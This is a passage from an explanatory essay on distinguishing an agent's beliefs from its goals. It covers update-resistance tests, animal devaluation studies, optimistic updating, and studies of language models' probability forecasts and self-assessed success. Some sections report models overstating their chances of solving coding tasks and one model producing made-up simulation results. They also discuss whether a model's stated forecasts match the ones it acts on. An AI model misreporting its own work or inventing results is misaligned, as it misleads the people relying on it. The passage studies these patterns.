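| Accurate belief, 4 to 1 preference for sun | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

After 20 days, the test easily distinguishes the Beta(8,2) believer from the agent with the preference. But even after 100 days, the stubborn believer bets at almost the same odds as the agent with the preference, and neither has changed its odds much.

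The remaining tilt of each belief follows a simple formula. If N is the sum of the two starting counts and n is the number of new days, the tilt is

0.4 × N / (N + n).

The agent's tilt falls from 0.4 to 0.2 once it has seen as many new days as its prior represents, which takes 10 days for the Beta(8,2) believer and 1,000 days for the stubborn one. Reducing the tilt to 0.05 takes 70 days and 7,000 days (about 19 years) respectively. The test therefore works only if the new evidence outweighs the prior, and the observer usually doesn't know how strong the prior is.

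If the observer can read the forecast exactly, even a small change may be enough. A fall from 0.800 to 0.764 after 100 days implies that N is 1,000, and the observer can check this by predicting the forecast for later days. A forecast that did not move at all would suggest a goal or a belief held with complete certainty, like Jim's. Under Bayes' rule, no observation the agent considers possible can lower a probability of 1. Bets are rarely precise enough for this method, and a fall of 0.04 could easily be noise.

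The observer can also ask the two agents for a forecast with nothing at stake. The stubborn believer will answer 0.76 and the agent with the preference 0.4. The believer would also leave its umbrella at home, whereas the other agent might take one because it expects rain and dislikes it. This is why the second half of Smith's formula matters. A desire persists and also moves the agent to do something about it, while a stubborn belief that the sun will shine only makes the agent behave as if it will.

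**An agent with both a false belief and a preference.** Suppose that the Beta(8,2) believer also values a dollar four times as much when it is sunny. It starts by betting as though the probability of sun were 0.94. This figure falls to 0.82 after 20 days and 0.76 after 100, and approaches 0.73 with more data. An observer might call the whole state a belief because the bets move, or a goal because they remain too high. The data remove the part of the bias that comes from the false belief but not the part that comes from the preference.

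This test also distinguishes Ada and Ben, who made the same bets on rain and responded in the same way to a single barometer reading. If it rains on half of all days and Ben keeps learning from them, his odds of rain will fall from 2 to 1 towards evens. Ada will keep betting at 2 to 1, because she already had the right odds of rain and a dollar is still worth twice as much to her when it rains and she needs a taxi.

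In optimistic predictive processing, a goal is a stubborn prediction, so the difference between a belief and a goal is a matter of degree. The forum post *Direction of fit* describes a handshaking robot with a single parameter that controlled how far it updated its prior when it shook someone's hand. At a low setting it did not update and its handshake was forceful, while at a high setting it updated completely and its handshake was passive and weak. The update-resistance test can measure this parameter, but any line an observer draws between the robot's beliefs and its goals is arbitrary.

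### Goals that change with experience

The test assumes that contrary evidence does not change a goal. This is true of an agent whose designers fixed its preference matrix C, but some active inference agents learn their preferences. Sajid, Ball and colleagues argue that this is useful because a good reward function is hard to write down. Their agents learn which outcomes they can achieve and come to prefer those outcomes.

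According to Junker and colleagues, the agent first explores to learn what to expect in each place. It then starts learning preferences and comes to prefer the outcomes it observes most often. It updates its preferences by the same rule as its beliefs about what it will observe, adding to counts as in the Beta example.

If this agent began with a 4 to 1 preference for sun, stored as counts of 8 and 2, the preference would fall to 0.53 after 20 days and 0.44 after 100, the same figures as for the Beta(8,2) believer. The update-resistance test would classify the preference as a belief, even if the agent used it only to choose between actions.

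Junker and colleagues illustrate the problem with such preferences by sending the agent to an Italian village with one restaurant. The agent doesn't know what it wants, so it orders at random and keeps a tally. By chance it orders spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, so it begins to favour spaghetti, which raises the tally further. After several days of eating only spaghetti, it concludes that it enjoys spaghetti and eats it for the rest of its life. The taste of the food has no effect on this process. People, by contrast, can decide after one bite that they dislike a food, however often they have eaten it.

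Similarly, in the simulations, an agent that meets obstacles more often than the goal state learns to prefer the obstacles and seeks them out. Sajid, Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's learned niche can look counterintuitive in reinforcement learning terms, since it may minimise reward. Junker and colleagues object that if the same evidence updates preferences and beliefs by the same rule, the two will converge, which makes it hard to explain how the agent could like one thing and expect another. They think storing the preferences in a separate matrix doesn't solve this.

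In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) describe another agent that learns its preferences without rewards. They tested it in the grid game FrozenLake and in a small 3D world. When the environment stayed constant, the agent learned precise preferences and acted to satisfy them. When the environment kept changing, the agent remained uncertain about its preferences and went on exploring. Its uncertainty reflects how variable the world is, as it would in a good belief.

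Goals may still need to respond to evidence. Junker and colleagues set out an argument from the philosopher Colin Klein's *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* about a thirsty agent that learns its water is contaminated. If the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" is what makes the agent drink, it has to resist revision. Otherwise, the agent could remove the mismatch between expecting a drink and not having one by ceasing to expect it. But once the agent learns that the water is contaminated, it needs to revise the prediction.

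One could give the agent a special rule for contaminated water. Klein argues that this rule can't be ordinary Bayesian updating, because a long period of thirst without a drink would then count as evidence against the prediction, and the agent would gradually stop expecting to drink just when it most needed to. The agent could instead predict that it drinks water when thirsty unless the water is contaminated, but it would then need further exceptions for every other situation in which drinking is a bad idea. An agent with separate desires can solve the problem more simply by keeping its other beliefs and coming to prefer bottled drinks to tap water.

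Klein's example shows that the observer has to choose the right kind of evidence. The agent's desire for water should survive a long drought, which is evidence that it will not get water, but should give way to contamination, which is evidence that getting the water would be bad. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* makes a similar point in defending the view that to desire something is to believe that one has a reason to do it. If someone offers you a spare plane ticket to China, you decide whether you want it by thinking about the sights, the food and the weather, and you may lose the desire if you learn that there is nothing to be said for going. On this view, one state is sensitive to evidence about reasons and can also motivate, so it would count as both a belief and a desire.

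### Devaluing the outcome or breaking the link

Yon and colleagues describe a rat that presses a lever because it desires food and believes that food will follow. Psychologists who study animal learning can change the desire and the belief separately. Making the food unpleasant should change the rat's goal. Delivering food just as often when the rat does not press should change its belief about what pressing achieves.

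For example, the heater agent gives warmth a probability of 0.8 with the heater on and 0.3 with it off, and prefers warmth to cold by 4 to 1. If it develops a fever and comes to prefer cold by 4 to 1, its forecasts should stay the same. If a neighbour's boiler starts to warm the room, so that the probability of warmth is 0.8 with or without the heater, only its forecasts should change. The table uses the same expected free energy formula as before.

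| Situation | Forecast of warmth, heater on | Forecast of warmth, heater off | Preference, warm to cold | Turns heater on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4 to 1 | 0.64 |
| Fever | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 to 4 | 0.31 |
| Neighbour's boiler | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 0.50 |

The agent uses the heater less whether it has a fever or its neighbour's boiler is on, so this doesn't show which state has changed. The observer could find out by offering it a free warm room. With a fever the agent would refuse, but with the boiler on it would still prefer a warm room to a cold one.

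*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, reports the classic devaluation experiment. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and also gave them another kind for free. They then made some of the rats ill after they ate the earned pellets, and the others ill after they ate the free pellets, so that each group developed an aversion to one kind. When the rats had access to the lever again, those with an aversion to the earned pellets pressed it less than the others did.

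The lever produced no pellets during this last stage, so the rats could not have learned from it that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They must have combined what they already knew about the lever with their new dislike of the pellets. Illness alone doesn't explain why they pressed less than the comparison group, because both groups had been ill.

Hammond's *The Effect of Contingency upon the Appetitive Conditioning of Free-Operant Behavior* (1980) is the classic study of the link between action and outcome. Rats pressed a lever that delivered water with a fixed probability in each second they pressed it. Hammond then made water equally likely in seconds without a press. Pressing was as likely to produce water as before, but the rats no longer needed to press to get it, and they pressed much less.

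Another possible explanation for this result is that free water made the rats less thirsty, so Hammond's procedure might have reduced the value of water as well as breaking the link. Dickinson and Mulatero addressed this kind of problem in 1989 by training rats to perform two actions for two different rewards and then giving one of the rewards for free. The rats reduced the action that earned the free reward more than the other action. If they had only become less hungry or thirsty in general, both actions should have fallen equally. A rat could still tire of one reward in particular, so this control does not exclude every effect on value.

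Devaluation also depends on whether the animal has learned that the value has changed. The forum post *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes work by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine with rats that could press a lever for sugar water or pull a chain for food pellets. In the test, rats pretrained while thirsty pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. Rats pretrained while hungry did not show this preference. The post interprets this to mean that rats have to learn from experience that sugar water is especially satisfying when they are thirsty.

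Salt seems to work differently. In the other experiment in the same post, researchers injected rats with chemicals that produce a feeling of severe salt deprivation. They then presented a stick that the rats associated with a spray of salt water, but without the spray. The rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed at it, although they had never experienced salt water while short of salt. If changing an agent's needs doesn't change its behaviour, that therefore doesn't show that it has no goal, because it may not yet know what the change means for the outcome it was pursuing.

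Actions can also survive devaluation because they have become what psychologists call habits. Adams found in 1982 that rats whose lever pressing had earned 100 rewards pressed less after he devalued the food, but rats that had earned 500 rewards did not. A rat that still presses when it no longer wants the pellets is not pursuing them, though a simple update-resistance test might count its persistence as evidence of a strong goal. If a network keeps acting as before, an observer should check in the same way whether the action's outcome still matters to the network.

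### Good news and bad news

The Beta believers count every day equally. People may give more weight to good news, in which case a belief could resist only unwelcome evidence. If 40 of every 100 days are sunny, an agent that gave rainy days half weight would count the 60 rainy days as 30. Its forecast of sun would settle at 40/70, or about 0.57, instead of the true rate of 0.4.

More data could not remove this tilt. The agent's odds of sun, 4 to 3, are twice the true odds of 2 to 3, so in the long run it would bet exactly like an agent with accurate beliefs and a 2 to 1 preference for sun. The update-resistance test would therefore misclassify its remaining tilt as a goal. To find the mistake, the observer would have to ask for the probability of sun with nothing at stake. This agent would answer 0.57, and the one with the preference would answer 0.4.

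Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan reported this kind of uneven updating in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011). They asked 19 volunteers in a brain scanner to estimate their chances of experiencing 80 unpleasant events, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, the volunteers saw the average probability for someone in similar circumstances, and they later estimated their own chances again. On average, they changed their estimates more when the probability they had seen was lower than their first estimate (counted as good news) than when it was higher.

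Shah, Harris and colleagues argue in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that this pattern is a statistical artefact. The problem is similar to the one in Harris's work on comparative optimism, described in the section on the controllability test. A person's risk depends on both the average and what she knows about herself, so the average may be good news for her even if it is higher than her own estimate.

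The disease from that section shows how this can happen. It affects 5% of people, but everyone thinks it affects 10%. Everyone has taken a test for it, and a positive result multiplies the odds of having the disease by four, while a negative result divides them by four. Researchers tell everyone that the true rate is 5%, and they all apply Bayes' rule.

| Test result | First estimate | Researchers' classification | Correct second estimate |
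|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 31% | Good news, since 5% is lower | 17% |
| Negative | 3% | Bad news, since 5% is higher | 1% |

Everyone has learned that the disease is rarer than they thought, so everyone should lower their estimate. The researchers would see people with a positive test respond strongly to good news, while people with a negative test seem to ignore bad news and even move in the opposite direction. They would report optimistic updating in a group that updated correctly. If everyone had started by underestimating the average risk, the same classification would have made them look pessimistic.

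Shah and colleagues found that simulated unbiased agents could produce the apparent bias. They then compared people's updating with the Bayesian standard in five experiments and found no evidence of optimism. They also concede that every available method of analysis has important weaknesses.

In a 2017 reply, *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, Neil Garrett and Sharot applied Shah and colleagues' approach to their own data and reported that the bias remained. They also argued that Shah and colleagues' experiments had confounds, and that correcting for these revealed optimistic updating about positive events too. The dispute is partly about how an unbiased person would revise an estimate after seeing an average, which researchers have to calculate from the person's own estimates. Testing an agent on a series of sunny and rainy days is easier because each day is clearly good or bad news. An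 observer can show one copy of the agent a run of sunny days and another copy an equally surprising run of rainy days, then compare how far each copy's odds move.

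## Optimism in language models' forecasts

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will estimate the probability of almost any event when asked. An observer can try the controllability test on them by comparing these estimates with the true probabilities. Some researchers have collected forecasts of events that a model can influence, and others of events that it can't.

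### One event, two questions

The main source on models' forecasts of events they can't influence is *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), which contains 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, small businesses, exercise routines and town policy. In one, a student preparing for a final exam has attended most of the classes and revised, but is still unsure about a few topics. Cho and Koshiyama asked each model for the probability that the student passes and, separately, for the probability that the student does not pass. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 72% and 20%.

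They score each pair of answers with a number called Skew:

Skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad)).

For the exam, Skew is 72 − (100 − 20) = −8, where the part in brackets is the probability of the good outcome implied by the answer about the bad one. Cho and Koshiyama count a negative Skew as pessimism and a positive one as optimism. The exam's result is unusual for GPT-5.4, whose average Skew over all 60 scenarios is +10.0.

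Of the 16 models tested, from eight companies, 14 had a positive average, ranging from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for Zhipu's small GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged −5.1 and −7.7, although Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged +6.1.

It is less clear that these numbers measure optimism. If we remove the brackets, the formula becomes

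Skew = P(good) + P(bad) − 100.

The good and bad outcomes now enter the score in the same way, so swapping them leaves it unchanged. A positive Skew means that a model's two answers add up to more than 100, but it does not show which outcome the model gives the higher probability. Cho and Koshiyama mention a model that puts a startup's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%. With a Skew of −15, that model would count as pessimistic, though it rates success almost five times as likely as failure.

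An optimistic forecaster gets a Skew of zero if its probabilities are consistent. The agent that inflated its odds of every good outcome fourfold gave sun a probability of 0.73 when the true figure was 0.4. If it gives rain 0.27, its answers add up to 1, and its Skew is zero even though it overestimates the chance of sun by 33 percentage points.

Cho and Koshiyama also report six models' average answers to each question in a smaller run. The table uses these averages to compare each model's direct estimate of the good outcome with the estimate implied by its answer about the bad one.

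| Model | Good outcome, asked directly | Good outcome, implied | Average of the two | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 44.2 | 50.8 | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 44.5 | 49.4 | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 43.6 | 46.7 | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 48.8 | 51.3 | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 44.4 | 46.3 | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 51.1 | 47.3 | −7.7 |

On average, Haiku and Gemini Pro, which count as optimists, give good outcomes slightly lower probabilities than Sonnet, which counts as a pessimist. Even these averages cannot show whether a model is biased toward good or bad outcomes, because the scenarios are invented and have no true probabilities. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that Skew measures a model's consistency with itself, not its distance from the truth.

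### Stated odds, a change of subject and a warning

One check on the score used 15 extra items whose text gave the probability or enough information to calculate it, as with a graduate programme that accepts 25% of applicants. Every model reported the right figure, and the average offset was 0.00. An agent that multiplied the odds of all good outcomes by four would have answered 57% for that programme, so these models don't apply that kind of tilt to every number they handle. This check can't replace the update-resistance test, because reporting a stated rate doesn't involve learning from evidence.

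Models respond to information in a scenario. Adding one sentence of good news, such as a startup having kept several customers for years, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, and adding one sentence of bad news lowered them by 7 to 10. GPT-5.4's Skew stayed positive and Sonnet's stayed negative in both cases.

Another check varied whether the scenario happened to "a person", "you" or "a close friend". This changed the results by less than 2 points in both models tested, and Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the models are not trying to please the user. The check is less informative for the controllability test than it looks, because all three versions concern an outcome the model can't control. Telling a model that "you" are taking an exam, for example, doesn't let it study for one. A goal that works only through actions therefore could not bias the forecasts in any of the versions.

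Finally, Cho and Koshiyama added a warning to GPT-5.4's instructions that AI systems tend to overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and told it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points. They compare this drop with its Skew of 10.0 and conclude that the warning removed about a third of the bias. That comparison is doubtful, because a model that followed the warning would lower its estimates of good outcomes and raise its estimates of bad ones. If it did both equally, its Skew would not change.

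### Before and after post-training

Developers first train a language model to continue text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, which produces a chat model. Cho and Koshiyama compared base and chat versions of eleven models.

| Model | Base Skew | Chat Skew | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
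| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered Skew in all of Alibaba's Qwen models and raised it in all of Meta's Llama models. Skew is the sum of a model's two answers, so the change is in how much probability the model assigns to whatever outcome is named in the question. For the smallest Llama model, the sum rose from about 66 to about 107 after post-training.

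The figures for some base models are less reliable because only about 11% of the Mistral base model's answers, and about 60% of those from the two largest Llama base models, were in a usable format. Models in one family probably also share much of their post-training, so the four Llama pairs are not four independent pieces of evidence. The changes are still large, and the two models in each pair share the same architecture and earlier training, so post-training very likely affects the score.

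### Forecasting one's own success

A model's own tasks are different because its actions help decide whether it succeeds. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines what a good forecast would be at each step *t* of a task:

cₜ ≈ P(Y = 1 | hₜ).

Here cₜ is the confidence the model states, hₜ is everything that has happened so far, and Y is 1 if the task succeeds. The forecast is unconditional because it averages over whatever the model may do next.

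A goal of succeeding shouldn't make a model's forecast of its own success too high. Trying hard raises the model's success rate along with its forecast, just as an agent that turns on a heater is right to expect a warm room. If the forecast exceeds the success rate, the model is wrong about what it will do or what its actions will achieve, or it doesn't use its stated forecast to choose its actions.

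In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changes to several files. A second copy of each model, which could read the files but couldn't run or change anything, estimated the chance of success. It made one estimate before any work began and another after reading the first copy's finished patch, or proposed set of changes. In a further version, the researchers told the second copy to look for bugs before estimating.

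| Model | Tasks solved | Forecast before work | Forecast for finished patch | Forecast after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The forecasts for finished patches are the most useful for the controllability test. Before work begins, the agent can still affect the outcome, but a copy of the model reading the finished patch can't. For GPT and Claude, the forecasts were about as inflated after the work as before it. Forecasts for finished patches are also close to action-conditional, because the action has already happened. Under the sharper test, GPT's forecasts have a conditional tilt of 38 points, which suggests a biased belief about code.

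In a comparison on 25 tasks, both GPT and Gemini gave GPT's patches higher average forecasts. GPT gave its own patches 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. This may be partly justified, since GPT solved more tasks than Gemini. A wish to succeed would not explain why Gemini rated GPT's patches above its own.

Copies of Claude that watched the work in progress became less confident but no better at predicting which tasks Claude would solve. Their average forecast was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% halfway and 17% at three quarters, by which time it was below the true success rate. It fell by 46 points on tasks that Claude went on to solve and by 38 points on tasks it failed.

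In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten models 499 software tasks. After each tool call, such as running a command or opening a file, they asked the working model to forecast its own success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Perhaps doing the work builds confidence and watching it doesn't, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

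Smaller models seem to overestimate their success more. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success on tasks in a computer terminal before acting. The average forecast exceeded the success rate by 13 points for GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, by 22 for Tmax-9B and by 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. All the models lowered their forecasts for the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

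Applying the simple version of the test to these results and OptimismBench gives a misleading answer. The models' forecasts of their own tasks have large tilts, and no tilt is established in forecasts of other people's exams, so the test would indicate a goal. But OptimismBench has no true probabilities, so it could not have found a tilt, and the forecasts for finished patches show that the overconfidence does not depend on control.

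### Betting on the forecast

A stated forecast may also differ from the one a model acts on. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of nine work contracts, each for one programming task. Each contract paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them, which means accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

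After experience with eight contracts, the models' average forecasts were still above 50%. The models decided roughly as an agent would if it maximised expected utility and believed its own forecasts. Barkan and colleagues take this as evidence that models report their confidence reliably. If so, the overconfidence is a belief in the ordinary sense, since it guides what the models do as well as what they say.

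But the problem of Ada and Ben also arises here. Barkan and colleagues inferred each model's utilities from its decisions and stated forecasts, and found that the models dislike risk. Suppose a model privately gives itself even odds on a task but doubles the odds whenever it reports them, so it reports 67%. If it is indifferent to risk, it accepts contracts only when its private estimate is above 50% and its report is therefore above 67%. An observer who trusted the reports would conclude that the model believes its chance on the task is 67% and that losing a dollar matters twice as much to it as winning one, and this would predict the same decisions.

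Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, which is the ideal rate, but its forecasts fell by much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to strong risk aversion. It could also mean that experience corrected the estimate Sonnet used for its decisions more than the forecasts it reported.

### Samples that drift towards the ideal

A model sometimes answers one question with an accurate number and another with a shifted one. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) invented a hobby called glubbing and showed GPT-4 how many hours a week 100 people spent on it, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10. One version of the prompt described glubbing as healthy and graded longer hours higher, while another described it as harmful and graded shorter hours higher.

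When asked for the average, GPT-4 gave answers that did not differ significantly from the real distribution, whether glubbing was good or bad. When asked for the first number that came to mind, it gave answers that averaged 46.7 if glubbing was good and 36.5 if it was bad. Without grades, or with grades assigned at random, the answers did not shift significantly.

This resembles the agent in the section on luck, which gave sun a probability of 0.4 in its weather model and 0.73 in its plan. The observer in that section could detect the wish by changing what the agent wanted while keeping the facts the same, and Sivaprasad and colleagues did much the same by reversing the grades. However, the first number that comes to mind is not a forecast, so a model that answers 36.5 hasn't made an error about how much people glub.

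Their evidence about everyday topics is weaker. They asked GPT-4 for the average, the ideal and a spontaneous number in 36 categories, such as hours of television per day. In 24 of them, the spontaneous number was on the ideal side of the average, which would be unlikely by chance. But most of the spontaneous numbers were close to 3 whatever the question. For calories eaten in a day, the average spontaneous answer was 3.7, although GPT-4 put the typical intake at 2,400 and the ideal at 2,000. Most of the categories are things people should do less of, and their averages are above 3. A program that always answered 3 would therefore be on the ideal side in 26 of the 36.

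The later version, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), is much larger. According to the project's summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), it covers 500 concepts and 15 models, and the pull towards the ideal grows with model size and post-training. In a medical example, GPT-4, playing a doctor, tended to recommend recovery times shorter than the average, shifted towards its own idea of the ideal. A hospital that used such a number as a forecast would send patients home too early.

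### Where the tilt might come from

People's writing may be more positive than the world it describes, and a model trained on it could pick up that tone. If so, base models should overestimate the known frequencies of good outcomes, especially in languages whose texts are most positive. Cho and Koshiyama found that the average Skew of 17 models differed by less than 2 points across six languages, and five of their eleven base models had a negative Skew. These results are weak evidence against the explanation, because Skew does not measure how much a model favours good outcomes.

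Agreeableness fits the OptimismBench scores better than optimism does. An agreeable model gives too much probability to whatever outcome a question names, good or bad, so its Skew is positive. GPT-5.4-mini did this, averaging 57 for good outcomes and 56 for bad ones. Asking about outcomes nobody cares about, such as whether an odd or an even number of people will attend a meeting, would test this explanation. If the probabilities for odd and even still add up to more than 100, the cause is agreeableness, not optimism.

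But agreement can't be the whole explanation. In a pilot with ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked models how strongly they would recommend an action and how strongly they would recommend the alternative. GPT-5.4's score on this version was −37.4, so its two ratings added up to only about 63. Six of the seven models had negative scores. The alternatives were not always exact opposites, which makes the numbers hard to interpret, but a model that agreed with everything would have rated both options highly.

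Human raters could also have taught models to sound confident. If so, the tilt should appear or grow during post-training and depend on what the raters reward. The Llama and Qwen results partly fit this prediction. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesise that Meta's reward favoured helpfulness, which earlier work links to overconfident answers, while Alibaba's gave more weight to truthfulness. A direct test would train several copies of one base model with different rewards and compare their forecasts with known outcomes. If the copy rewarded for helpfulness became the most overconfident, the raters would be the likely cause. That result would not show whether the reward had produced a false belief, a habit of speech or a preference.

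To show a real preference, an experiment would have to change the model's aims, keep the facts fixed, and find that its forecast changes. The glubbing experiment comes closest, but it measured spontaneous numbers. An experimenter could repeat it with the finished patches from Kaddour and colleagues' study. One copy of a model would aim to get the patch accepted, another would aim to get it rejected, and both would estimate the chance that it works. Neither copy could change the patch, so effort would not affect the result. If both answered 73%, the cause would probably be a mistaken belief about the code. If their estimates differed, the experimenter would still need to ask each copy to bet on the patch, because an agreeable model might change its answer to suit its instructions without changing its bets.

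## How language models respond to contrary evidence

The update-resistance test assumes that a belief changes in response to contrary evidence. An observer can check this in a language model by asking for a probability, presenting evidence and asking again. Several groups have done this since 2025. Some models hardly changed their estimates, and one gave up a strong belief almost completely.

### Updates that point the right way

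In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested base models, taking probabilities from the models' next-word predictions rather than asking for them. In one item, a speaker was about to name a favourite author, and the researchers compared the probabilities of Jane Austen and William Shakespeare. They then added that the speaker preferred reading social observers, and compared the two names again. In separate runs, they measured the probability the model assigned to this remark when the speaker was an Austen reader and when the speaker was a Shakespeare reader. If the remark is four times as likely from an Austen reader, the odds of Austen over Shakespeare should rise fourfold under Bayes' theorem.

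One measure of how a language model responds to evidence is the correlation between the update its own likelihoods call for and the update it makes. This correlation was 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 0.74 for a Qwen model with 14.8 billion. Across all the models tested, it was strongly correlated with the logarithm of the number of parameters (r = 0.906).

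A correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would still score 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also fitted a line to the updates, whose slope would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian. For the smallest and largest models in each family, the slopes were between 0.30 and 0.48. At a slope of 0.48, evidence that should quadruple the odds only about doubles them. Noise in the estimated likelihoods also flattens the line, so it may explain some of the shortfall.

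Giving all evidence too little weight makes a model learn slowly, but it doesn't make a belief permanent. If the agent with the Beta(8,2) belief about sunshine counted each day as half a day, it would take 20 days instead of 10 to halve its tilt, and its estimate would still approach the true rate.

Chat models also tend to update in the right direction when researchers ask them for probabilities. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, used 240 short scenarios, each with a hypothesis, one sentence that strengthens it and one that weakens it. For instance, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. In all 15 set-ups Jhang tested, including recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points.

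When Jhang introduced the new sentence with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned", the models' probabilities moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less in 13 of the 15 set-ups. In several set-ups, the reported wording also made models move in the wrong direction more often. A careful person would discount an anonymous report too, but discounting alone would not make wrong-direction movements more common. Jhang doesn't claim that any movement was the right size, because the data record only whether a sentence should raise or lower the probability.

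The same experiments show how a model can seem to resist evidence when it doesn't. Models asked for a single number often choose one at the end of the scale, and a forecast already at 100% can't rise in response to good news. Asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them made such extreme answers 6.5 to 39 percentage points less common, depending on the set-up.

Researchers need a problem with a known answer to check the size of an update. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, generated worlds with eight invented classes of protein. They told the models how probable each class was at the start and how each experiment worked, then gave them the results of up to six experiments. Models that had to answer without reasoning first were far from the correct probabilities after only a few results. When these models also chose the experiments, their final probability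 for the true class was at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian's.

With reasoning switched on, these errors almost disappeared, and Google's Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal Bayesian. A harder version had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and its answers were poor. Some failures involved made-up simulation results. Once it could run code, it came close to the correct probabilities.

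These results show that models can calculate an update, but not that they will revise their own beliefs. The prompt supplied the starting probabilities, much as some OptimismBench items stated the base rate, so the models had no earlier belief of their own to revise.

Filbry and colleagues also checked whether a model's probabilities for related future events were consistent. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule of probability. When they asked the questions in one chat, contradictions fell to one in 10 scenarios for Gemini and one in 30 for Gemma. Someone who asks for the first forecast in one chat and the second in another may therefore mistake this inconsistency for an update. Asking the first question in several chats would show how much the answer varies without any evidence.

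### Holding on to an earlier answer

A rational agent cannot predict which way its next piece of evidence will push it. If it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it should be more confident today. In symbols, if *b* is the agent's present probability and Δb the change still to come,

E[Δb | b = p] = 0 for every p.

Statisticians call this the martingale property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) use it in *Martingale Score* to detect beliefs that entrench themselves. They fit the line Δb = M × b + constant across many questions, where b is the starting belief, Δb is the change in it, and M is the score. If M is 0.1, a model that starts at 0.9 will move 0.08 further upwards on average than one that starts at 0.1, so each tends to move towards the side it already favours.

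He and colleagues tested six models on three kinds of question: forecasts of events, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. A separate model read each step of the reasoning and estimated how strongly it supported the answer. When models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. Telling the models to think critically made little difference. The average was 0.072, compared with 0.075 with no instruction.

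A positive score can arise without bias. Suppose a model hedges in its first sentence, before it has thought about the question, and says 60% when the facts it already knows justify 80%. Thinking would then improve its answer by moving it further in the direction it already favoured. In forecasting, however, He and colleagues found that set-ups with higher scores were less accurate. At a score of 0, the models did slightly better than someone who always answers 50%, and at 0.04 they did worse. He and colleagues could not show the same relationship for the paper decisions, where the "correct" answer is itself a noisy human judgement.

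He and colleagues looked only at how models respond to their own reasoning. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave models outside evidence, one fact at a time. Their conversations use invented words so that models cannot rely on what they already know. For example, a model might be told that a Kitylu is normally Deraw, asked whether a particular Kitylu is Deraw, and then told about an exception. Some conversations require reasoning through chains of such general rules, which Sadhu and colleagues call default reasoning. Others involve inheritance, where a category passes its properties down to its subcategories unless something blocks them.

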